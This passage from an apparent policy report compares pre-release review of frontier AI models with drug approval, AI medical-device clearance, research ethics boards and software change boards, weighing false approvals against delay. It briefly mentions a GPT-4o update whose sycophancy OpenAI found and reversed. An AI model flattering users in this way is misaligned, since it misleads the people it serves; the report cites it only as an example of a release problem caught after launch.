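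A second government's tests would be a useful check. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute was among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But in September 2026 there were reports that the institute might not receive new American models, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would reduce the risk of a leak but would also remove experienced testers who don't answer to the US commerce secretary.

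### Two proposals for a gate in law

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Two proposals describe how such a law might work.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes making approval compulsory for the largest AI projects, as it is for new drugs and aircraft. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards.

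Salvador acknowledges several difficulties. Developers might release models without permission, and nobody has settled what a model must show to be ready for deployment or how to test it reliably. The regulator would also have to excuse safe models early and keep paperwork down. The training gate is especially hard to run well because there is no model to test yet, so the regulator would have to predict what the model will be able to do.

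In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) starts from the events of June and wants Congress to create an AI security review agency. The agency would have enough money and staff to test models, and emergency powers written for AI instead of borrowed from export law. It would apply the same process to every frontier developer and choose remedies in proportion to the problem. Allied countries might eventually accept each other's reviews.

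The obvious objection to a new agency is that the companies it regulates, or whichever party is in power, would come to control it. Rasser replies that this danger is greater without an agency, citing the worldwide shutdown in June that followed from one company's unverified claim about another's product. This is a good criticism of the current system, although Kessler insists that the government did its own assessment. But it doesn't show that a new agency would resist pressure any better. That would depend on details such as who can dismiss the agency's head and whether it must publish the reasons for its decisions.

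A clear legal power would also be easier to use. The Commerce Department has a reason to hesitate before banning another model because of the doubts about export law, and a purpose-built law would remove those doubts. Rasser's agency might therefore make each intervention fairer but intervene more often. Its officials would still have more to fear from a visible disaster than from a good model that arrives late.

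If the proposal in *Certified Safe* had been law in June, Fable 5 could not have launched without formal approval. The approval might have taken longer than the 19 days that users lost, but customers would have known about the wait before they built on the model. Under Rasser's proposal, Amazon could have taken its report to an agency with the staff to check it and the power to order a smaller remedy than a shutdown. Rasser's approach would suit models that run on a developer's own servers, while an approval requirement makes more sense for a model whose weights anyone can download.

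### What the states require

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and none of them requires a developer to get approval before a release.

| Law | Approval needed? | What developers must disclose | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | No | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | No | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
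| **Illinois's SB 315**, from January 2027 | No | Similar information | Yes, every year from 2028 |

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so on its own it gives the company little reason to postpone a valuable launch. A public finding that the company broke the law could do more damage.

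Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits add little delay, since the developer doesn't have to wait for the auditor before each launch. An audit could reveal that a company has been skipping its own reviews, but it may come months after a harmful model is released.

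The duty to report incidents will produce better evidence about false approvals, because regulators will hear about some harms that companies might not otherwise have disclosed. A company that shelves a useful model has no incident to report, so the duty will produce no evidence about false refusals.

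## What drug and medical-device approval shows

Drug regulation has left much better records of false approvals and false refusals than AI has. A US company must test a new drug on people before selling it, usually in three phases, the last of which often involves several thousand patients. FDA staff then examine the results and decide whether to approve the drug. Reports of side effects and later withdrawals are evidence of false approvals. Other countries often approve the same drug sooner, which gives some evidence about delay and false refusals. Congress also changed the rules abruptly in 1962 and 1992, so researchers can compare drugs introduced before and after each change.

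### Fewer drugs after 1962

Before 1962, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. The thalidomide disaster helped persuade Congress to pass a stricter law, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old one. The new law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, let the FDA regulate how they tested it, and removed the time limit on its reviews.

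In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether the 1962 Drug Amendments had left patients better off. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman modeled the market before the law to estimate what would have happened without it. In the model, companies want to offer more drugs when people buy more prescriptions and spend more on doctors, and each year they close part of the gap between the number they want to offer and the number they already offer. Peltzman estimated from 1948 to 1962 data that this part was about two-thirds. The model predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

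Losing those drugs would do harm only if they were useful. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would have dropped as doctors gained experience with it. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 averaged 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch, and the same share three years later. From small changes in price, he estimated that buyers wasted only $0.4 million on a year's new drugs in the first year after launch, while getting benefits worth $43 million more than they paid.

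Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits, plus about $50 million because fewer new drugs meant less price competition. Even after subtracting a generous estimate of the waste the law prevented, its effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

Peltzman also checked the result against expert opinion. The American Medical Association had rated 80 of the new drugs from 1960 to 1962, and by his strict reading of the ratings, 16 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper. Only 9 of the 94 rated drugs from 1964 to 1970 fell into that group.

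Those ratings allow a rough estimate of the law's error rates. If the rated drugs were typical, the number of questionable drugs fell from 8.3 to 1.5 a year and the number of good ones from 33.2 to 14.6. If the law caused the whole decline, it kept out 81% of the questionable drugs and 56% of the good ones, or almost three good drugs for each questionable one.

Peltzman thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results as the law, because waste, measured in money, took up roughly the same share of new drugs' value before and after the law.

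### Would the drugs have appeared anyway?

The estimate depends heavily on the model's prediction of 41 drugs a year, which is based on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. The model attributes that fall to market conditions, and so predicts a recovery. But chemists might have used up the easiest discoveries, or thalidomide might have made companies more careful everywhere. In either case, the number could have stayed low without the law.

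Britain is a useful comparison because it had the same science and had also experienced thalidomide, but didn't have the American law. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% that Peltzman's model gives for the later period. The comparison therefore supports most of the effect he estimated, although the baseline is only two years. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the effect, since a company that gives up on a drug because of American rules often won't sell it in Britain either.

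His estimate of the benefits is easier to doubt, because he assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor may keep prescribing a useless drug in good faith. Companies run controlled trials for this reason, and steady sales are only weak evidence that a drug works. Doctors did learn something, though, since the questionable drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year.

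Peltzman also acknowledged that this method doesn't work for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He analyzed those separately and concluded that they made the law's net cost larger. A few such drugs could easily matter more than all the ordinary ones, so the 5% to 10% figure is best read as the law's effect on ordinary drugs.

Most of the loss that Peltzman describes happened without an FDA refusal, so a count of refusals would miss it. By 1976, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. A company that expects to spend that much drops many drugs before applying for approval.

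### The drug lag

Until the mid-1990s, most new drugs reached Europe before the United States. Critics called this the "drug lag" and blamed the FDA. According to Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, by the late 1980s a typical drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to US approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review.

Comparing countries partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. If European patients already take a drug that Americans can't get, researchers can see how well it works and estimate how much it would help Americans.

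But adding up such losses for all the drugs that the FDA eventually approved leaves out the harm it avoided by waiting, as it did with thalidomide. A fair comparison has to include every drug that another country approved first, even those it later withdrew. Researchers also need to know when the company applied in each country, because a company that applies in London two years before it applies in Washington has caused that lag itself.

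A country that approves a drug later can also learn from its use elsewhere. Grabowski and Wang found that the less time a drug had been on sale abroad before its US launch, the more reports of serious side effects there were in the US. Waiting therefore made American patients safer, but only because European patients took the drug first. If every country waited for another to go first, they would all delay the drug without gaining this information.

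### The user-fee law of 1992

Under a law Congress passed in 1992, drug companies pay the FDA a fee with each application, and in return the agency promises to meet deadlines for its decisions. It now aims to decide on 90% of the most important drugs within six months and 90% of the others within ten months, down from an original target of twelve. By 2006, fees paid for 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre, according to the National Academies.

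Average approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 over about a decade. They were already falling before the law. But in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the drop to the law, with most of that effect in the first five years.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compared the benefits and harms of faster drug approval under the new law. They calculated the economic value of getting drugs sooner and converted it into a gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they used the drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even if they attributed all the harm from those drugs to the law, the loss was about 56,000 life-years.

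That "extreme upper bound" may be far too low, because it relies on side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily to the FDA, and most go unreported. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and that raised the risk of heart attacks. The estimate based on these reports was 1,349 deaths. In 2005, Graham and colleagues used data on patients in a Californian health plan to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, of which 44% were fatal. At about 16 years lost per death, Vioxx alone would have taken 630,000 to a million life-years, several times the law's estimated benefit. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these deaths came from a mathematical model built on a number of assumptions.

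Even if the higher figure is right, the law is responsible only for the harm that a slower review would have prevented. If the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a longer review, the law did more harm than good. But if the FDA would have approved it about seven months later, and Merck would still have withdrawn it in 2004, the delay would have spared patients roughly a ninth of the harm, or 70,000 to 110,000 life-years. In that case, the law was still worthwhile. Whether the law did more good than harm across the hundreds of drugs it covered therefore depends on what reviewers would have decided about Vioxx.

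NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* remarks that the evidence for the FDA's own policies is weaker than the evidence the agency requires to approve a drug.

### Did faster reviews make drugs more dangerous?

In *The risk we bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson compared faster and slower reviews of drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001, accounting for how many people used each drug, how novel it was, and whether other countries had it first. AHRQ, a US health agency, summarized her results for 310 drugs in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. A review that was ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths in the drug's first two years on the market.

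Faster review can still be worthwhile despite an 11% increase in reported deaths. The 310 drugs had 17,797 reported deaths, or about 57 each, so a review ten months shorter is associated with about six more deaths per drug. If people report only one death in ten, the true increase is about 63. Even if the faster review caused all of those deaths, approving a drug ten months earlier would be worthwhile if it saved more than about six lives a month.

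Grabowski and Wang studied drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002 and found no link between review time and serious reactions, but they did find more reactions to novel drugs. The FDA reviews novel drugs fastest because patients need them most, so a simple comparison would link faster review to more reactions even if the speed did no harm.

Both studies controlled for novelty, so novelty doesn't explain why they disagree. Olson's data include the very slow reviews from just before the law, which averaged 31 months. This gives her more variation in review speed, but also more chance that something else changed over the period, such as doctors' willingness to report side effects.

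Grabowski and Wang also point out that the law should have had opposite effects on safety, because its deadlines gave reviewers less time but its fees paid for more reviewers. If the two effects roughly cancel, a study could find no overall change even though rushing is harmful. An AI company that shortens its reviews without hiring more reviewers would get only the harmful effect.

### Approvals just before a deadline

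Averages can also hide what happens in the last weeks of a review. In a March 2008 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the FDA's deadlines, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have serious problems later. Of these drugs, 14% were later withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label, compared with 3% of the others.

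The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the study, only about 28% of approvals came at that point, so the two sides may have been sorting the drugs differently. FDA officials also said they had recently relaxed their rules on meeting deadlines.

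Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He admitted leaving out four or five of the warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The difference is still large, but these percentages represent only about 13 drugs approved near deadlines and 11 others. If five of the 13 were misclassified, the rate near deadlines would drop to 9%.

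*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the study to a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more of these problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The paper explains that an agency that cares about safety might still rush because a missed deadline is immediately visible and Congress can cut the agency's budget, while a hasty decision may do no visible damage for years.

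Data on the FDA's outside advisory committees suggest that rushing mostly harms the end of a review, when staff settle what the label should say and how to manage the drug's known risks. Some drugs whose reviews were rushed may therefore have deserved approval, but with better warnings. An AI company that rushes the last week of a review could similarly approve a model that is fit for release but has the wrong filters.

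Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, added other plausible explanations to the analysis, and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, was defending his own agency, and Carpenter was defending his own research.

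One problem for Carpenter's interpretation is that easy cases finish early. If reviewers approve an obviously safe drug in month seven and argue about a doubtful one until month ten, the drugs approved just before the deadline will be riskier even if nobody rushes. The FDA can also meet the deadline without approving the drug, by rejecting the application or telling the company what it still has to fix.

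Dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to review therefore provide a better test. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including more deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed the most.

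There is no obvious reason for risky drugs to be ready just before Christmas, unless companies time their applications that way. This pattern is the best evidence that hurrying itself is harmful, even without an official deadline or a penalty for missing one. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review.

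AI developers also face dates of this kind, such as the Google conference just after GPT-4o's launch. A company could reduce the pressure by announcing a launch date only after the review is finished. It could also count a request for more evidence as meeting the deadline, so that reviewers don't have to approve a system to finish on time.

### AI devices that already need approval

The FDA already reviews some AI systems. By August 2026, it had cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. These devices typically help doctors find signs of disease in scans.

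Nearly all of them reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to test the device on new patients. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. A new kind of device with nothing to compare it to can take another route, called De Novo, which requires separate evidence that the device is safe and effective.

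Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves a lot of testing, but small losses can build up. Suppose the FDA accepts a device that finds 2% fewer tumours than the one it was compared with, and another company then compares its own device with that one. After ten such steps, the newest device could find 18% fewer tumours than the first, although each looked equivalent to the one before. If nobody tested the first device properly, there may be no good evidence for any of them. Anthropic took a similar risk when it based part of its case for Claude Opus 5 on its assessment of Fable 5.

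Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked whether the missing evidence mattered. They matched AI devices on the FDA's list to its database of recalls in November 2024 and sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries mentioned a trial on new patients, a test on old data, or no clinical validation.

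According to MedTech Dive, 60 of 950 devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the numbers.

A recall doesn't prove that the FDA should have refused the device, because many recalls only require the manufacturer to correct a fault. A popular device also has more users to notice its faults. But an AI system that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, since a doctor who trusts it has no reason to look again.

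*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in June 2026, examined 903 devices and found that those missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly were recalled at an estimated 3.3 times the rate of others, but the plausible range, from 0.97 to 10.71, includes no difference. If the link is real, part of the risk depends on how staff use the device, and testing the software alone would miss it.

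Tinglong Dai, the lead author of the 2025 study, wants manufacturers either to run proper human studies first or to receive approvals that expire unless later evidence shows that the device works, according to Optometry Times (2025). Requiring studies first would delay about 15 devices without a recall for each one with a recall. The delay is worthwhile only if one faulty device harms patients more than waiting for 15 sound ones does, and if the studies would have found the fault. The case for studies is stronger if many of the other 890 devices don't help patients, but nobody knows whether most of them do.

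### What carries over to frontier models

AI that reads medical scans resembles a drug much more closely than a chatbot does, because it does one job and researchers can check its answers against biopsies or later diagnoses. Even so, a 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that medical AI with strong results before launch often does worse in ordinary hospitals. A frontier model has millions of uses, and no single outcome could serve as the measure of success, as survival does in a cancer trial. Setting a different error rate for each disease therefore has no direct equivalent for a model that helps with homework, hacking and medical questions.

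A drug also contains the same molecule after approval as it did in the trial, so the trial remains relevant for as long as the drug is on sale. A developer may update an AI model every few months, so evidence about it goes out of date much faster.

Trials can answer some questions about AI, as the study of 153 laboratory novices showed, but the worst misuse is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign criminals access to a model and count the attacks. Drug trials also miss rare harms. Trials with several thousand patients normally wouldn't detect a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, according to Grabowski and Wang, so the FDA relies on reports after a drug's launch.

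Those reports can take years. Only half of all new black box warnings come within seven years of a drug's launch, according to a study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Most frontier models will be out of use long before then. Developers can find some problems much faster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy, because millions of people start using a model at once and developers can search their logs. But if a model causes harm gradually, its successors may be on the market before anyone notices, and it will be hard to tell which model was responsible.

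The same delay also takes up a far larger share of a product's useful life when the product is replaced quickly. The table uses assumed useful lives of 15 years for a drug, as in one of Peltzman's estimates, and 200 days for a frontier model.

| Delay | Share of useful life lost |
|---|---|
| Ten months for a drug | 5.6% |
| Thirteen days for a model | 6.5% |
| Thirty days for a model | 15% |
| Ten months for a model | All of it |

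By this measure, the thirteen-day limits on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon were about as long as an extra ten months of drug review. A drug-style review of a frontier model would amount to a ban unless the developer could start it well before the model was finished. (The comparison leaves out the size of the benefit. Losing 6% of the life of a cancer cure matters more than losing 6% of the life of a slightly better chatbot.)

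The most serious difference between drugs and AI models is who suffers from a mistake. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient, who also gets the benefit and can weigh one against the other with a doctor. This was a large part of the case for giving dying AIDS patients experimental drugs. When someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the victims never agreed to take the risk. Strong demand for a model is good evidence that it would benefit its users, but it isn't evidence about the harm to everyone else.

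Peltzman's confidence in the market depends on the same condition. Buyers gradually abandoned the drugs that experts considered ineffective, so those drugs made less money. Customers will also stop paying for a model that gives useless answers, and a release board can reasonably leave much of that problem to them. But a criminal who finds a model good at writing attacks will keep paying for it, so a board can't conclude from strong sales that releasing the model did more good than harm.

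## What ethics boards and software change boards show

An AI company's review board is a small committee that reads what the people seeking approval have written. In that respect it is less like a drug regulator than like two older kinds of board, ethics boards and change advisory boards. Ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, must approve research on people before it begins. Change advisory boards approve changes to software that a company's staff or customers already use. Researchers have studied both, and AI researchers have also run experiments on their own reviewers.

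### One study, many ethics boards

A study that runs at many hospitals often needs approval from several boards, so researchers can compare how the boards treat the same plan. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for a study of patients with brain injuries, for which 66 hospitals in 18 countries had sought approval. The median wait for approval was 114 days. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took one day, while a British hospital waited 535 days. The boards also disagreed about what kind of study it was. Those in 14 countries considered it purely observational, those in France and Hungary considered it an intervention, and those in the other two countries put it somewhere in between.

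No board rejected the study, so the boards differed only in how long they took and what they asked for. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports a similar spread in review times, from one day to 303, when 68 hospitals reviewed another study. Most of the hospitals used a simplified procedure called expedited review, which took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for full-board review.

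Many of the changes boards request are minor. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two study plans that researchers submitted to 35 boards in all. Of the 19 boards that received the first plan, 11 asked for no changes. Across both plans, the boards asked for 65 changes to consent documents, about a third of them to grammar and readability. Only four boards wanted to change the research itself. The boards at the two coordinating hospitals asked for the most changes. They may have fixed most of the problems before the other boards saw the plans, in which case the later reviews added little except delay.

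Review boards can be quick and consistent. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports on a project to improve hospital care that was reviewed by 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review, and approval took an average of 14 days. But the local researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit their applications. An AI company that times only its board's deliberations would similarly miss the weeks that staff spend preparing for them.

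### Two committees, the same papers

Every board approved the brain injury study, so it can't show how often boards disagree about a refusal. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, have twice measured such disagreement between committees reviewing papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

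Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on 882 papers in 2021 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on 35%. If each paper had a correct decision, one committee was wrong about each of those 203, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, because both committees can make the same mistake.

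For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Similarly, if an AI company's board unanimously agrees to release a model, a different board with the same evidence might still refuse.

Some of the disagreement does little harm. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the papers that divided the committees, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. For an AI system exactly at the approval threshold, releasing and withholding have the same expected loss, so it hardly matters if two boards disagree about it. The more worrying cases are those where one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

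Reviewers agreed even less about ethics. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If every flag was justified and the two sets of committees worked independently, each caught only about 13% of the papers with ethical problems. If most flags were false alarms, the reviewers may have caught a larger share of the real problems, but they also sent many papers to ethics review unnecessarily. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

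Cortes and Lawrence warn against making consistency the goal, since two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. To test the 2014 reviewers' judgment, they compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. Among accepted papers there was almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers traced to other outlets, those with higher scores did get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

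Citations are a crude measure of quality, but Cortes and Lawrence could use them to check the rejections because a rejected paper often appears elsewhere. An AI company usually can't check its refusals this way, because a withheld model isn't released elsewhere. It could still copy the rest of the experiment by having two panels review the same tenth of its cases without knowing about each other. This took about 10% more reviewing at NeurIPS. A company releases too few frontier models to learn much from those alone, but it could include its more frequent minor updates.

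### Replacing many boards with one

An obvious remedy for inconsistent boards is to use only one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required this since 25 January 2018 for most studies it funds that follow the same plan at several sites, according to NIH's *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*. Federal research rules later added a similar requirement. The aim, according to the *NIH Single IRB Policy Evaluation Framework Report*, was to make reviews more efficient without weakening protection for participants.

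The change has not clearly made approval faster. In an early pilot, hospitals that handed their review to another board got approval in 81 days on average, versus 121 at the one hospital that used its own board. But *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* found the longest waits at sites that used the standard national agreement for sharing reviews. Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *October December 2024 Quarterly Report* gives a 2024 average of 99 days for studies under an outside board and 77 for those its own full board reviewed. None of these comparisons is very reliable, because the sites or studies also differed in other ways.

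*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop for people from 47 institutions, including hospitals, funders and regulators, and explains why the time savings may have been small. A hospital that hands over its ethics review remains responsible for the research on its premises, so most hospitals still require researchers to submit the study internally. Some then repeat nearly the whole review. The lead researchers also have to coordinate paperwork between the single board and every hospital, and few have the training or staff to do this.

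Participants also pointed out that most institutions already approved low-risk studies in under two weeks, so arranging a single review could take more work than it saved. They asked for a rigorous study of when a single board helps.

In Europe, the brain injury study's waiting times depended on how each country divided the work.

| Route to approval | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Local boards only | 50 days |
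| One central approval for the whole country | 98 days |
| Central approval, then a brief local check | 104 days |
| Central approval, then a full local review | 189 days |

Timmers and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between local and central review. But hospitals in the same country often waited for the same central decision, so the data contain fewer independent comparisons than hospitals. Countries with central boards may also be slower for other reasons. The longest waits were where a hospital's own board reviewed everything again after the central one, as Green and colleagues also describe in the United States.

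### Counting the lives lost to delay

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from ethics rules concerns ISIS-2, an international trial of drugs that prevent or dissolve blood clots in heart attack patients. American hospitals enrolled patients more slowly than British ones, which critics blamed on stricter American consent rules. Whitney and Schneider estimated that the delay cost 6,538 lives, according to Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*

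Such an estimate multiplies the delay by the number of lives the treatment saves each year. If the delay was six months, the treatment would have to save about 13,000 lives a year for the estimate to reach 6,538. The calculation assumes that ethics rules caused the whole delay, although hospitals in two countries can recruit at different speeds for many reasons. It also assumes that doctors would have started using the treatment as soon as the results came out.

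The estimate also depends on which trial is chosen. ISIS-2 found a treatment that saved many lives, but many trials find that a treatment is useless or harmful, and delaying those trials leads to far fewer deaths. An estimate for ethics review as a whole would have to average over all the trials it delays and subtract the harm it prevents.

Hunter calls Whitney and Schneider's argument relatively balanced, but objects that other critics have used it to support far more sweeping claims. A recent example is the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of Whitney's later book. The review suggests that the stricter American system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands.

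Christie and colleagues made a simpler estimate for Australia, where 36,000 people a year died of cancer. Survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 lives, and ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months. Two months is a sixth of a year, so they estimated that delay killed about 60 Australians a year. This assumes that all the improvement came from research that had to wait for an Australian board. If only a tenth did, the figure would be six.

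These weaknesses make the figures unreliable, but delay can still be harmful. Even if ethics rules caused only a tenth of the deaths that Whitney and Schneider estimated, they would have caused about 650 deaths by delaying one trial. ISIS-2 also shows that the conditions attached to an approval can cause more delay than the review itself. If the consent rules slowed enrollment, more frequent board meetings would not have sped it up.

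### Whether ethics boards protect people

Researchers can't weigh those losses against the harm that ethics boards prevent, because they have no measure of that harm. In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards. The studies described how boards worked, how long they took and how much they varied, but offered little information on how well they protected participants.

This means there was no good evidence of a benefit, which doesn't show that there was no benefit. Showing that would take a study large enough to detect a protective effect if there were one. Suppose one participant in 10,000 suffers a serious avoidable injury without ethics review, and a board halves the risk. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group, and they would have to let one group join studies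 that no board had reviewed.

Some of the benefit may also go unrecorded, because researchers who expect a review may drop a dangerous plan before they apply. Peltzman found the same effect among drug companies, which dropped many useful drugs before the FDA could refuse them. A lack of refusals therefore doesn't show whether a board is preventing a lot of harm or none.

Watching boards at work provides some indirect evidence. Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews at 10 large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits. Members may have made that comparison privately before the meeting. If they didn't, the boards spent time on wording but skipped the question that should decide whether a study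 goes ahead. An AI review board could make the same mistake by checking whether a system card is complete without asking whether the release would do more good than harm.

### Software change boards

Evidence about software is easier to collect, because companies make changes often and usually find out soon whether they work. The best-known findings are in the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals about how they work and how well their software performs. More than 31,000 people answered its surveys over the six years to 2019. DORA grouped respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers by how quickly and reliably they delivered software.

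DORA's 2019 report found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure. It also found support for the idea that extra approvals make things worse, because teams then release larger, riskier batches of changes less often.

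The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks. DORA counts speed as part of performance, so a slow approval process lowers a team's rating even if it prevents failures. The failure rate is a fairer test, but it can also mislead. Suppose 20% of changes to fragile software fail without a board and 15% fail with one, while 15% of changes to sturdy software fail without a board. If only the teams with fragile software have boards, both groups have a 15% failure rate. The boards seem useless, although they prevent a quarter of the failures those teams would otherwise have.

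This bias is plausible because DORA itself reports that organisations often add approvals after something goes wrong. The failure rate also counts a brief glitch and a week-long outage as one failure each, so a board that stopped only the worst changes might barely lower it.

In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim drew a stronger conclusion from earlier DORA surveys. They found no correlation between outside approval and the change fail rate, and wrote that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". A survey can't establish that, because it doesn't show what would have happened to the same teams without a board. Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or failure rates. This makes it less likely that DORA's result was a fluke, but both surveys could have the same bias.

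The surveys are evidence against a very large benefit. If boards halved the failure rate, the benefit would disappear from the data only if teams with boards would fail twice as often as other teams without them. That is possible, but a much smaller difference between teams would be enough to hide a small benefit.

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings. It recommends peer review, automated tests to catch mistakes, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A board would help with coordination and important decisions about speed and risk instead of approving individual changes. DORA's 2019 report also found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, so some of the harm may come from confusing procedures.

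Routine chatbot updates are similar to the changes DORA studied because the developer can reverse them quickly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. That update combined several training changes, which made it harder to tell which one had caused the problem. A slow review board could encourage developers to combine more changes in each update. But a new frontier model is a large change however the company organises its reviews, and a developer that releases the model's weights cannot take them back. The evidence against change boards is therefore much less relevant to decisions about releasing a frontier model or its weights.

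### Ethics review of AI research

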